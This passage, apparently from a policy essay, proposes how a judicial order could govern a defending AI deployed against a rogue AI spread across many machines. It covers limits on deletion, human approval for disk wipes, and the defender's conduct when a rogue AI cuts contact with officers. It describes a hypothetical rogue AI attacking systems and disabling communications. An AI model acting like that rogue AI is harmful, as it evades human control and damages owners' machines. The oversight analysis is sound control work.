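Under a public order, the defending AI would be more like a police officer carrying out a warrant. The PlugX warrant listed every step the FBI could take, which suited malware that was the same on every machine. Copies of a rogue AI can differ from machine to machine, so a judge would have to leave some of the method to the defending AI and set firm limits on the result. For example, the order could allow the defending AI to delete the rogue AI's files on machines that had attacked somebody within the past hour, and to shut a machine down if deletion failed. The order could also forbid reading the owner's documents, require a record of every command,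 make a named official responsible for telling the owners, and expire after two days.

The order should require a person to approve the harshest measures. A defender would have to ask an officer before wiping a disk, and the officer could look at the evidence and call the owner if there was time. Officers could not properly examine each of 10,000 machines, but most should never need a wipe. If careful deletion failed on 1,500 of them, 50 officers would have 30 cases each, which would be hard but possible to finish in one night.

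An order also has to say what happens when the defender loses contact with those officers. Participants in the RAND exercise expected that a rogue AI might compromise the telephone network. If the defender keeps going without contact, nobody can stop it when it makes a mistake, but if it stops whenever contact fails, the rogue AI can halt the defence by cutting a cable. A judge could let the defender keep blocking traffic and carrying out deletions that officers had already approved, but require it to leave new machines alone until it regains contact with a person.
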